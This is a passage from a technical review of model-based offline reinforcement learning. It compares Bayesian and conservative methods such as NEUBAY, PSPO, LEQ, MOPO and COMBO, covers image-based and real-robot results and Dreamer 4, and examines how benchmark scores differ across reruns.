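Lin, Fu and colleagues write that their approach avoids explicit uncertainty estimation, but also that it penalises state-action pairs where the models disagree. Like MOReL's estimate, it therefore misses errors that all the models share. Like MOBILE, these methods compare models by value, not by predicted position or speed.

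### Finding out at test time which model holds

The Bayesian objective treats the true model as a hidden part of the state, which stays fixed while the policy acts. As the policy collects a history $h$, the belief changes according to

$$P(m \mid D, h) \propto P(m \mid D)\, P(h \mid m, D)$$

In the cart example, one failed push moves all the probability to the world with the wall. In practice, a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, learns to react to its history without computing this formula.

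The policy has to train on rollouts in which the hidden model stays fixed. If rollouts switched between networks, as MBPO's do, the wall would appear and disappear, so a cart that kept pushing would eventually get through, and its imagined return would be 0.82 instead of the correct average of 0.45.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the objective with a two-armed slot machine that allows 100 pulls. The first arm pays a reward of 1 half of the time. The second arm never appears in the log, and an ensemble's disagreement is about ten times larger for it than for the first. With a large enough penalty on disagreement, the agent always pulls the first arm. The Bayesian agent tries the second arm for a while and then commits to whichever arm seems better.

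A simple rule shows roughly what is at stake. Pull the unlogged arm ten times, stay with it if it pays at least six times, and otherwise return to the logged arm. The expected totals over 100 pulls are:

| Chance that the unlogged arm pays | Penalised agent | Agent that tries it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 45.0 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 46.8 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50.0 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 79.1 |
| 1 | 50 | 100.0 |

The penalised agent always wins when the unlogged arm is worse, but by at most five points, and it can lose by fifty when that arm is better. If the unlogged arm's chance of reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, trying it earns 60.2 points on average. An agent without memory gains nothing on average from trying the arm, because it would have to choose one arm for good and both are worth 0.5 per pull on average.

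The result depends on that assumption about the unlogged arm. If the old controllers avoided an action because they knew it was bad, trying it again is a waste. Mistakes in the bandit are also unusually minor, since a bad pull loses only one reward. Suppose instead that the unlogged arm were equally likely to yield 0.8 per pull or to break the machine at the first pull. The expected total from trying it would be 40, so the Bayesian agent would also avoid it. If the possible reward were more than 1 per pull, however, the agent would try the arm despite the same risk of breakage, and an engineer with only one machine might not want to take that risk.

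Ni and colleagues also prove that there are datasets on which the Bayesian policy beats the robust one by a definite margin with positive probability. The proof uses a bandit with a rarely logged arm and does not establish how common such datasets are.

### NEUBAY

Ni and colleagues applied this idea to simulated robots with NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian". It trains 100 dynamics models and draws one for each rollout. The policy and the critic are both recurrent. Each rollout starts from a logged state and its recorded history, which the policy takes as input.

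NEUBAY has no penalty to keep the values from exploding, so it relies on long rollouts instead. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the untrained value of an edge-of-reach state keeps 53% of its weight after 64 steps but only 0.6% after 512, so the model's predicted rewards matter more in longer rollouts.

Two measures make such rollouts possible. The first is layer normalisation, which rescales the vector of the network's $k$ hidden features to length $\sqrt{k}$. A single prediction can then move the state by at most $\sqrt{k}\,\lVert W \rVert$, where $W$ is the output layer's weight matrix, so predictions drift at most linearly with the number of steps. This limits how large errors become but does not make any single prediction more accurate. In tests on 18 combinations of training and evaluation data, the largest errors exploded in 16 without layer normalisation and in none with it.

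The second measure is a stopping rule that ends a rollout when the models' disagreement exceeds their highest disagreement on any logged state and action. On 21 of the 23 tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, which is competitive with the leading conservative methods. The next table shows how the average changed when Ni and colleagues altered one component at a time.

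| Change | Average score |
|---|---|
| none | 80.1 |
| stop at the 99.9th percentile of logged disagreement | 69.6 |
| stop at the 99th percentile | 45.1 |
| stop at the 90th percentile | 22.5 |
| always 256 steps | 70.6 |
| always 10 steps | 24.8 |
| always 3 steps | 14.8 |
| 20 models | 71.6 |
| 5 models | 65.9 |
| SAC as the underlying algorithm | 70.3 |
| no memory | 75.8 |

Rollout length matters most by far. Stopping rollouts at the 90th percentile kept them to about 1 to 10 steps, the usual range in this field, and the Q-values then far exceeded the returns the policies earned. This agrees with what Sims and colleagues found when they ran short rollouts without a penalty.

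The SAC row qualifies the title's claim that NEUBAY works without explicit conservatism. NEUBAY normally uses REDQ, which trains several Q-functions and computes each target from the lowest estimate among a random few of them. Ni and colleagues do not count this general protection against overestimation, which SAC has in a weaker form, as conservatism. Their definition is reasonable, but it still allows some pessimism in the value estimates.

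### Adding a penalty to NEUBAY

Ni and colleagues also put an uncertainty penalty back in, with the disagreement divided by its average over the log:

| Dataset | λ = 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Hopper medium | 54.2 | 52.2 | 105.8 | 74.0 | 64.8 |
| Hopper random | 24.5 | 48.2 | 40.1 | 31.6 | 18.8 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 110.6 | 110.9 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 28.8 |
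| HalfCheetah random | 37.0 | 35.6 | 32.7 | 19.3 | 1.2 |

On average, a small penalty makes no difference and a large one lowers scores, but the effect varies widely between datasets. At λ = 0.2, Hopper medium gains 51.6 points, while the mean of the other eleven datasets falls from 82.5 to 78.1. Choosing the best λ for each dataset would raise the overall average to 86.8, but making that choice again requires the simulator. The comparison also favours λ = 0, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the learning rate of the memory and the share of real data for each dataset without a penalty.

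The Hopper medium dataset comes from a single mediocre policy, so it covers little of the state-action space. Ni and colleagues find that NEUBAY is weakest on narrow data of this kind and suspect that the ensemble represents the posterior poorly there. A hundred models trained on the same narrow data may well make predictions that are too similar outside it.

NEUBAY still relies on uncertainty estimates, since it uses disagreement to decide where to stop every rollout. As with MOReL's threshold, only the order of the estimates around the cut-off matters, not their scale. Ni and colleagues accept that disagreement ranked errors only moderately well in some tests, with a rank correlation below 0.6 in 5 of the 18. The position of the cut-off is also critical, and setting it at the 99th percentile lost 35 points.

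NEUBAY's stopping rule has a weakness that the ablations do not isolate. MOReL assigns a large negative reward where a rollout stops, whereas NEUBAY uses the estimated value of the final state. A policy that heads straight for unfamiliar states gets short rollouts, in which this untrained value is barely discounted. This might be one reason why a penalty helps so much on some datasets.

### Averaging without memory

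The policy's memory accounted for its whole advantage in the bandit but contributes little on the robots. Removing it lowered the D4RL average by 4.3 points, entirely because of one dataset, Hopper medium-replay, where the score fell from 110.6 to 47.2. On the other eleven datasets, the version without memory scored slightly higher (78.4 against 77.4), as it did on average over the nine locomotion datasets of NeoRL, a benchmark with narrower data. Ni and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about these robots is mild enough for the policy to get most of what it needs from the current state. NEUBAY's locomotion scores are therefore good evidence that long rollouts help, but only weak evidence for adaptation at test time. Memory mattered much more in the AntMaze navigation tasks.

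Posterior sampling-based policy optimisation, or PSPO, does without memory altogether. In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, Lin and colleagues maximise the average return over an ensemble, but they do not treat its members as equally likely. They compare the critic's value $Q(s,a)$ with the Bellman target that each model $T$ would produce, average the squared difference over a batch to get $F(T)$, and set

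$$P(T) \propto P_0(T)\, e^{-\beta F(T)}$$

where $P_0$ is uniform and $\beta$ sets how strongly the mismatch counts. PSPO has no uncertainty penalty, and the paper calls it "pessimism-free". It does, however, penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy, to limit how often it chooses actions outside the data.

PSPO gives more weight to models that agree with the critic, and the critic may be wrong. If the critic values the cart's push at 0, the model with a wall matches it exactly, while the model without a wall predicts 0.9 and has a squared mismatch of 0.81. PSPO would then give more weight to the model with a wall, although the log contains no evidence about whether there is one. If the critic valued the push at 0.9 instead, the model without a wall would get more weight. Lin and colleagues give conditions under which the critic, the policy and the weights settle into a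 consistent combination, but that combination can still describe the wrong world. PSPO's main objective also draws a new model at every step, so the wall can appear and disappear within an episode. Lin and colleagues note that drawing one model per episode would recover the Bayesian objective.

### When a policy goes on learning

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the choice between the two objectives should depend on what happens after training. If the policy will keep interacting with the world, they want offline training to leave uncertain actions enough probability that the policy can try them, remember the outcome and correct itself. Heavy conservatism gives such actions almost no probability, and later training may take a long time to recover them. Ni, Jain and colleagues accept that conservatism suits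 high-stakes deployment and that a moderate amount may be necessary in other settings too, since overestimated values return as soon as conservatism is relaxed.

The usual benchmarks can hardly settle the question, because they rarely measure whether a policy improves with experience. Ni and colleagues propose scoring a policy by its total return over several episodes, in a range of possible environments, and allowing it to remember earlier episodes. In the bandit, the score would then include both the ten trial pulls and every later round. Trying an unlogged arm that gives a reward 20% of the time would still lose about three points in total, while trying one that gives a reward 80% of the time would gain nearly thirty points in each later round.

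## Images, contact and real robots

Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots whose state is a short list of joint angles and velocities, recorded without error. A real robot may instead observe thousands of pixels from a camera, and its motion changes abruptly whenever a foot or finger touches something. The log may omit some of what determines the next state, and the reward may come only at the end of a long task. These conditions make learning from a model harder and change what an uncertainty estimate measures.

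### From pictures to compact states

A colour picture of 64 × 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, most of which describe the background, and a single picture doesn't show how fast anything is moving. A latent dynamics model therefore compresses the pictures seen so far into a compact state and predicts the next state instead of the next picture. The most common design is the recurrent state space model (RSSM), which the Dreamer family of agents made popular. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) used a version whose state has 230 numbers.

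An encoder computes the state $z_t$ from the previous state, the last action and the new picture $o_t$. A transition model predicts the same state without the picture. Training minimises

$$-\log p(o_t \mid z_t) - \log p(r_t \mid z_t) + D_{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)\,\Vert\, p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big)$$

averaged over the data, where $q$ is the encoder and $p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ the transition model. The first two terms require the state to contain enough information to reconstruct the picture and the reward. The last term pulls the encoder and the transition model together. Rollouts have no new pictures, so they use the transition model alone.

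An ensemble is easy to add to this design. Several networks predict the next compact state, and the disagreement between their predictions is the uncertainty estimate. But the networks are trained to predict the output of an encoder that is itself learned. If the encoder leaves out a small object, the predictions can agree perfectly on a next state without it. The last term in the loss encourages the encoder to leave out whatever is hard to predict, although the reconstruction term counteracts this.

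### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

Berger and colleagues tested whether ensemble disagreement in an RSSM tracks error in the robot's predicted physical state. They trained the models on four simulated tasks with camera input and added an ensemble of five networks that predict the next latent state. From each training run they took the ten starting states with the least disagreement and the ten with the most, and ran the policy inside the model for 50 steps from each. They then replayed the imagined actions in the simulator and compared the robot's true body positions with positions decoded from the latent states.

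The error grew along the rollout in both groups. From familiar starting states, disagreement stayed low throughout. From unfamiliar ones, it started high but soon fell to the same low level, although the error remained. By contrast, an ordinary ensemble trained on HalfCheetah's joint states gave unstable predictions and high disagreement from unfamiliar starts. Plots of the latent states suggest that the RSSM's disagreement fell because its rollouts moved back towards regions with plenty of training data, whether or not the real robot would have done so. Berger and colleagues call this an attractor, but describe the plots as observations rather than definitive findings.

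This could make a reward penalty too small to cancel a false return. Suppose a fallen robot stays on the floor and earns nothing in reality, but in the model it drifts back to walking over three steps and then earns 1 per step, for a discounted return of 97 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If the disagreement is 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 on those three steps and 0 afterwards, its discounted total is 1.4, so $\lambda$ would have to be about 70 to cancel the false return. If the disagreement had stayed at 0.8, a $\lambda$ of 1.2 would have been enough.

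Falling disagreement does not in itself contradict MOPO's theory, which requires only the error of the next prediction from the rollout's current state. Once the imagined robot is walking again, the model may predict its next step correctly. But the penalty for the false recovery must be as large as all the reward the robot receives afterward, and the disagreement estimate does not indicate how large that reward is.

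The RSSM's predicted rewards were also systematically too high. Berger and colleagues suggest that this is because the well-covered regions coincide with good behaviour. Their models learned from data collected by agents that were improving, so the bias might be weaker with a log from mediocre controllers. Some of the gap may come from the test, in which the robot replayed actions the policy had chosen in response to imagined states. A running robot that repeats a fixed sequence of actions can't correct a stumble. Berger and colleagues suspect that the limitation comes from how such models compress images. If so, a better uncertainty estimate alone wouldn't remove it.

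### Offline results with camera images

LOMPO, the image-based method of Rafailov and colleagues, penalizes disagreement among latent transition models. COMBO's conservative loss requires no uncertainty estimate, and Yu and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier latent-space methods on robotic manipulation from images. The clearest case is a robot arm opening a door after training on expert data, where COMBO succeeded in 96.7% of trials and LOMPO in 0%. Expert data cover few states, so an ensemble has little data for learning where its predictions fail. But this is only one task, and the result could also reflect other differences between the methods.

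V-D4RL, a counterpart of D4RL whose logs contain camera images, allows a wider comparison. In *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning*, Park and Lee (2024) collected scores for a walking and a running robot, which are averaged here. OfflineDV2 and MOPO penalise uncertainty about the dynamics in a Dreamer model, while DrQ+BC is a model-free method that stays close to the logged actions.

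| Data | Imitation | CQL | DrQ+BC | MOPO | OfflineDV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 1.0 | 10.2 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 30.2 |
| medium-replay | 20.8 | 11.1 | 36.8 | 20.9 | 59.0 |
| medium | 46.3 | 27.9 | 49.9 | 35.9 | 25.7 |
| medium-expert | 52.6 | 38.7 | 68.5 | 41.6 | 27.2 |

OfflineDV2 is far ahead on the two varied kinds of data but does worse than plain imitation on the two narrow ones. A latent model can evidently support good policies if the data contain enough different behaviour. The large gap between OfflineDV2 and MOPO on the replay data is harder to interpret because both use a dynamics penalty, but implementation seems to matter at least as much as the principle.

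Sims and colleagues found that RAVL did better on V-D4RL with an added dynamics penalty, so untrained values at the ends of rollouts are probably not the only problem there.

### Contact and hidden information

Suppose a robot's fingertip either touches a pen and moves it 2 cm or just misses and doesn't move it. The logged fingertip position is too coarse to predict which will happen, and each outcome occurs half the time. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 1 cm and a standard deviation of 1 cm, so the model assigns the highest probability density to a 1 cm movement, which never occurs.

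With enough data, every network in an ensemble learns this same Gaussian, so their means nearly agree and MOReL would treat the prediction as reliable. MOPO would penalise the full 1 cm of spread on every attempted touch, even though a hand has to touch a pen to pick it up. More precise sensors would remove the apparent randomness but leave an abrupt boundary between touching and missing, which a smooth network can easily put in the wrong place.

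In D4RL's contact-heavy Adroit tasks, a simulated robotic arm and hand with 28 degrees of freedom has to turn a pen, open a door or use a hammer. The data come from human demonstrations or from policies that imitate them. NEUBAY, which averages over plausible models instead of penalising uncertainty, scored 21.1 over six of these datasets, compared with 28.1 for MoMo, the best model-based method in the comparison by Ni and colleagues. NEUBAY scored close to zero on three of the six, but it scored 91.3 on data from policies imitating the pen demonstrations, where the previous best was 74.1.

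On the three datasets where NEUBAY succeeded, adding even a small uncertainty penalty ($\lambda = 0.04$) lowered its average from 42.2 to 33.7. The same penalty had made no difference on average for the running robots. One possible explanation, consistent with the pen example, is that predictions may be least certain where contact is useful, but the ablation does not test this.

### AntMaze and lower expectiles

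In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk to a goal in a maze and is rewarded only when it arrives. If the goal is 300 steps away and worth 1, its discounted value at $\gamma = 0.99$ is 0.049, and moving one step closer raises that value by only 0.0005. An uncertainty penalty that differs by more than this between two neighbouring positions can make the robot walk away from the goal. Sparse reward therefore makes the policy sensitive to small errors in the uncertainty estimate, even though it doesn't make the dynamics harder to predict.

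Park and Lee's method, lower expectile Q-learning (LEQ), needs no uncertainty estimate. It uses IQL's lopsided squared error in the opposite direction:

$$L = \big|\tau - \mathbf{1}(Q(s,a) > y)\big|\,\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2, \qquad \tau < 0.5$$

The target $y$ comes from a rollout. The error has weight $1 - \tau$ when the current estimate is above the target and only $\tau$ otherwise, so low targets count for more. If the rollouts from a state give targets of 0 and 10 equally often, LEQ's learned value at $\tau = 0.1$ is 1, close to the worst imagined outcome. IQL's estimate for two logged actions with these values was 9 at $\tau = 0.9$, close to the value of the best logged action.

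LEQ trains on ten-step rollouts, and each target is a λ-return, a weighted average of returns over different numbers of steps. (This λ is not the penalty coefficient.) A single update can therefore carry information about the goal reward back several steps. LEQ uses the ordinary Bellman update for logged transitions, because they contain no model error.

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over two datasets for each maze size. Park and Lee ran LEQ and MOBILE themselves and took the other figures from earlier papers.

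| Method | Small | Medium | Large | Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 79.0 | 57.5 | 15.4 | – |
| IQL | 74.9 | 70.6 | 43.6 | 12.0 |
| COMBO | 68.8 | 0 | 0 | – |
| RAMBO | 12.5 | 19.8 | 1.2 | – |
| MOBILE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LEQ | 82.7 | 52.5 | 59.4 | 40.8 |

On the six datasets left after excluding the ultra mazes, LEQ averages 64.9 and NEUBAY 28.8. TAP, which trains a transformer on logged trajectories and searches among the trajectories it predicts, averages 78.2. COMBO does without an uncertainty estimate but fails in the larger mazes, so removing the estimate is not enough to succeed there.

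Park and Lee's ablations suggest that MOBILE's uncertainty penalty was not the main cause of its zero scores. They rebuilt MOBILE with several of LEQ's technical improvements, and it still averaged only 1.8 over all eight datasets. Lowering the weight on imagined transitions from 95% to 25% raised the average to 26.6, so too little weight on real data had caused much of the failure. Adding a higher discount factor and longer rollouts raised the average to 35.7. The form of conservatism also mattered, since LEQ's average fell from 57.7 to 42.4 when Park and Lee replaced its lower expectile with MOBILE's penalty.

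LEQ performs worse than both CQL and IQL in the medium mazes, and its success rate there varies widely between training runs. Some corridors in these mazes lie close together on either side of a wall, and every model in the ensemble predicts that the robot can pass through it. Using a lower expectile doesn't correct this error, because all the rollouts include the same impossible shortcut. Park and Lee suggest better models or a larger ensemble, but more networks would help only if some of them predicted that the wall would block the robot.

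Longer rollouts, which helped NEUBAY on the running robots, hurt LEQ in AntMaze. Extending them from 10 steps to 15 lowered LEQ's average over the eight datasets from 58.8 to 46.4, and its success in the ultra mazes fell to zero. Ni and colleagues attribute NEUBAY's weakness in AntMaze to narrow data, contact that is hard to model and sparse reward. Adding a penalty with $\lambda = 0.04$ cut NEUBAY's average from 43.2 to 5.0 on the four datasets where it had any success.

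### Walking robots trained from a log

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* is the most direct test of MOPO's idea on hardware. It trained walking policies for the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. Its model uses joint measurements instead of images. To recover information missing from a single measurement, a recurrent network takes the last 32 observations as input and is also trained to predict contacts, such as whether a foot is touching the ground.

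Li, Krause and Hutter built a system in which five output networks predict the next observation, and the penalty is $\lambda$ times the variance of their means. The policy trains on 100-step rollouts with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from data generated by the current policy. They chose PPO over SAC, which MOPO uses, because PPO has proved more reliable for legged robots.

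The real robots walked well with the penalty set to $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 0.2$ they moved unstably and often collided with things, and with $\lambda = 2$ they stood still or made small, useless movements. In simulation, walking robots fell and collided when there was no penalty, but a robot arm did reasonably well at reaching without one if the data covered the task. A penalty seems to matter most in tasks where one bad prediction can cause a fall.

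The training data were mostly simulated. The table gives normalised performance on the real ANYmal D for different mixtures.

| Simulated transitions | Real transitions | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

The policy that collected the data scored 0.79, and a policy trained online in a carefully tuned simulator scored 0.88. The best offline policy beat both, though its lead over the simulator-trained one is about the size of its standard deviation. Replacing more of the simulated data with real data made the policy worse. The explanation offered is that real runs contain few falls and near-falls, so the model can't learn what leads to them. (The appendix describes collecting only about 200,000 real transitions, roughly an hour of walking, so the source of the larger amounts is unclear.)

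This is good evidence that a dynamics penalty can work on a physical robot. It is weaker evidence for learning from a robot's log alone, because the best mixture was four-fifths simulated data and only testing the policies revealed the right $\lambda$.

In other hardware work, the robot corrects its model with new data. *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* (2023) pretrains on logged data from a real robot and then continues learning online. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that the Mini Wheelbot, a small self-balancing unicycle robot, learned to race after 11 minutes of real data and substantially outperformed a conventional planning controller. Their method used model disagreement to determine where to end rollouts, but unlike an offline method, it also received new data after every round.

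### Dreamer 4 and recorded play

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) drops the uncertainty penalty and tackles a much larger problem. Its agent, Dreamer 4, learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without access to the game during training. Finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. An earlier Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), also found diamonds, but it learned through 100 million steps of its own trial and error.

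Dreamer 4 first trains a transformer with two billion parameters to compress and predict video. It then adds a policy that imitates the players and a network that predicts reward. Finally, it freezes the model and improves the policy on imagined rollouts that start from recorded situations. The loss in this last stage is

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}\ln \pi(a \mid s) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\ln \pi(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{N}\sum D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{prior}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

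where $D^+$ contains the imagined steps that turned out at least as well as the value network predicted, $D^-$ contains the rest, $N$ is the total number of steps, and $\pi_{\text{prior}}$ is a frozen copy of the imitating policy. Hafner and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.3$.

The last term replaces an uncertainty penalty with the kind of penalty that BRAC puts on its actor, applied to imagined states. If the players took an action one time in a thousand in some state, a policy that always takes it there has a divergence of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, and the divergence grows without limit for rarer actions. The policy can therefore favour the players' better actions but can hardly adopt one that none of them took. The first two terms also limit model exploitation to some extent, because they use only the sign of an outcome. A false gain of 1,000 on one imagined step pushes the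 policy no harder than a gain of 1, although it can still distort the value network.

The choice of training data gave some further protection. Hafner and colleagues trained the policy on recordings in which a player completes a task, but they trained the dynamics model on an even sample of all the play to avoid optimistic predictions. A model trained mostly on successes might predict success whatever the policy did.

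Dreamer 4 was the first agent to find diamonds in Minecraft from offline data alone, succeeding in 0.7% of 1,000 test episodes. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step towards a diamond, in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for a large vision-language model fine-tuned to imitate the players in the same dataset. Training the policy inside the learned model improved on imitation alone most at the hardest steps. People playing inside the model completed 14 of 16 tasks, but its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and it sometimes changes inventory items by mistake.

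Hafner and colleagues also trained the model on video of a robot arm. People could steer the arm inside the model to pick up objects, but the researchers did not train a robot policy in it. World models for robot arms are becoming more common. The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) lists Ctrl-World, a controllable model for manipulation, and WorldGym, which uses a world model to evaluate policies. Model errors are less of a problem in evaluation than in training, because a fixed policy may encounter them but has not learned to exploit them.

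## How MOPO, COMBO and model-free methods compare on benchmarks

Yu and colleagues' scores in *COMBO* (2021) average 66.8 for COMBO and 36.7 for MOPO over the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets. In the table Ni and colleagues compiled for their comparison with NEUBAY, COMBO's average is the same, but MOPO's is 70.3. Jackson and colleagues produced a third set of scores by reimplementing about ten methods in a single codebase and training each with five random seeds.

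| Method | COMBO's table (2021) | Compilation (2026) | Single-codebase rerun (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPO | – | 83.6 | – |
| EDAC | – | 76.0 | 69.9 |
| MOPO | 36.7 | 70.3 | 54.2 |
| COMBO | 66.8 | 66.8 | 48.4 |
| MOReL | 64.4 | – | 37.0 |
| CQL | 54.9 | 61.6 | 52.1 |
| IQL | – | – | 61.2 |
| Behavioural cloning | 25.1 | – | 39.8 |

MOPO is far behind COMBO and CQL in the first column and slightly ahead of both in the other two. MOPO's lead in the rerun is weak evidence that it performs better, because the scores vary so much between seeds. On Hopper's medium data, for instance, MOPO scored 46.6 with a standard deviation of 51.1.

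Average score is also only one way to rank these methods, and other criteria give different rankings. An engineer who can deploy only one policy may care more about avoiding a very bad result. On the nine non-random datasets, EDAC's lowest score in the rerun is 52.2 and IQL's is 43.8, while MOPO fell to 11.7 on one dataset and COMBO and CQL each scored below 13 on two. In the 2026 compilation, MOPO's lowest score on the same nine datasets is 62.8, just above EDAC's 61.3, although EDAC has the higher average. Someone without a simulator might care most about how much tuning a method needs, and someone with a particular logged dataset might care most about how the method performs on that kind of data.

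### Why MOPO's score nearly doubled

Ni and colleagues took their scores for MOPO, CQL and EDAC from the paper that introduced MOBILE, *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun and colleagues, 2023). The MOPO scores there are for a tuned variant, marked MOPO*. The data, code and settings all changed between the old scores and the new ones.

D4RL's locomotion datasets exist in several versions. Chen and colleagues note that MOPO's original scores are for v0 and the rerun scores are for v2. Behavioural cloning has almost nothing to tune, so its scores show how much the version can matter. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, it scores 6.4 in COMBO's table, where the figure comes from the original D4RL paper, and 108.1 in the rerun by Jackson and colleagues, who presumably used v2. On Hopper's medium-expert data, its score instead falls from 111.9 to 53.6.

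The code changed too. *Mitigating Distribution Shift in Model-based Offline RL via Shifts-aware Reward Learning* (2024) describes MOPO* as MOPO run on v2 with OfflineRL-Kit, a library by Yihao Sun, who also released MOBILE's code.

Tuning looks like the largest factor. Lu and colleagues nearly doubled MOPO's average by searching for better settings, so settings alone can produce most of a gain this size. A newer version of the data doesn't seem to be enough to explain it. Over the same ten datasets, MOPO averages 37.2 in COMBO's table, 41.0 in a table labelled v2 from Rigter and colleagues (who introduced RAMBO), and 65.0 in the 2026 compilation.

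That v2 label is somewhat doubtful, however, because the behavioural cloning scores on those ten datasets match COMBO's table, except that the Hopper and Walker2d values on random data are swapped. In another copying mistake, Ni and colleagues swapped RAMBO's medium and medium-replay scores, which doesn't change its average but would mislead anyone comparing results by kind of data.

The choice of baseline can make a new method look much better than it is. *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (Jeong et al., 2023) reported that its method, CBOP, outperformed MOPO by 116.4%. CBOP averages 79.3, so this figure is consistent with a comparison against MOPO's old average of 36.7. The improvement over the retuned MOPO is about 13%.

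### COMBO's unrepeated score

COMBO's average is the same in the first two columns because Ni and colleagues copied it from the original paper. Researchers disagree about which version of the data it comes from. Rigter and colleagues state that the COMBO, MOPO and CQL papers all used v0, while Chen and colleagues list COMBO's scores as v2.

Attempts to reproduce the scores have gone badly. *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reran the official code on the v2 medium datasets with one random seed:

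| Medium data | Published | Official code, rerun |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 54.2 | 71.7 |
| Hopper | 97.2 | 65.3 |
| Walker2d | 81.9 | −0.3 |

The pattern was similar on v0 with the recommended settings, so the dataset version probably isn't the explanation. In the same paper, a more heavily optimised reimplementation got lower and more variable scores than its developers had reported. One seed is little evidence for a method this unstable, and the official code depends on software from 2018 that is hard to reinstall. But in the rerun by Jackson and colleagues, COMBO also did poorly on Hopper, scoring 3.1 on the medium data and 2.8 on the medium-expert data.

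CQL did poorly on the same two Hopper datasets in that rerun, scoring 7.6 and 12.2, against 61.9 and 96.9 in the 2026 compilation. COMBO's loss extends CQL's, so an unsuitable setting or a fault in shared code could have hurt both. Jackson and colleagues say their scores match those of earlier implementations, which is hard to accept for CQL on Hopper.

The MOBILE paper therefore has the fairest comparison of MOPO, CQL and EDAC, because it uses the v2 datasets throughout, though not necessarily with equal tuning. The rerun by Jackson and colleagues is the fairest comparison that includes COMBO. COMBO's 66.8 and MOPO's 70.3 come from runs that differ in data, code and tuning, so the 3.5-point gap supports no conclusion about the ideas behind the two methods.

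*Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) reran CQL, IQL, MOPO, RAMBO and MOBILE on D4RL with OfflineRL-Kit, but its locomotion baselines do not include COMBO, so it does not directly compare COMBO with these methods on those tasks.

The leading methods are close together. MOBILE, NEUBAY, ADMPO and SUMO all average between 80.0 and 81.5, with training runs of one to three million gradient steps. VIPO has the highest average in the compilation, 83.6, and it still uses MOBILE's uncertainty penalty, which relies on ensemble disagreement.

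### Varied and narrow data

Yu and colleagues wrote in *COMBO* that earlier model-based methods did better on data from many policies (random and medium-replay), while model-free methods did better on narrower data (medium and medium-expert). The next table shows scores averaged over the three robots.

| | MOPO, 2021 | CQL, 2021 | MOPO, 2026 | CQL, 2026 | COMBO | EDAC | VIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
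| random | 20.2 | 17.7 | 25.9 | 14.0 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 32.0 |
| medium-replay | 53.2 | 42.5 | 87.1 | 69.5 | 66.9 | 83.1 | 95.1 |
| medium | 29.4 | 68.5 | 73.3 | 62.8 | 77.8 | 86.7 | 93.6 |
| medium-expert | 43.9 | 90.7 | 95.1 | 100.3 | 101.5 | 110.6 | 113.6 |

The 2021 scores fit the claim well. MOPO was ahead of CQL on both kinds of varied data and about 40 points behind on the narrow kinds. With the newer scores, MOPO is ahead on three of the four kinds and only 5 points behind on the other. Most of its earlier weakness on narrow data evidently didn't come from using a model.

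Part of the pattern still holds, in that a model seems to help most when the log contains many kinds of behaviour. This makes sense if the model has to learn from that variety how the robot responds to unfamiliar actions. The retuned MOPO is 2 to 4 points ahead of EDAC on varied data and 13 to 15 behind on narrow data. VIPO beats EDAC on all four kinds of data, but its lead shrinks from 11.9 points on medium-replay to 3.1 on medium-expert.

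The label "narrow" is itself debatable. Ni and colleagues class medium-expert datasets as having moderate coverage because they mix data from two policies. By their classification, NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage.

NeoRL, a 2021 benchmark, is a harder test. It uses nearly the same three robots, but its data come from more deterministic policies at three levels of skill, so the data cover fewer states and actions. The scores again come from Ni and colleagues and are averaged here over the robots.

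| NeoRL data | MOPO | COMBO | CQL | EDAC | VIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 19.3 | 27.5 | 33.0 | 29.9 | 52.3 |
| medium | 34.4 | 53.6 | 58.8 | 52.5 | 74.7 |
| high | 31.8 | 65.7 | 76.4 | 69.8 | 92.9 |
| **Average** | **28.5** | **49.0** | **56.1** | **50.7** | **73.3** |

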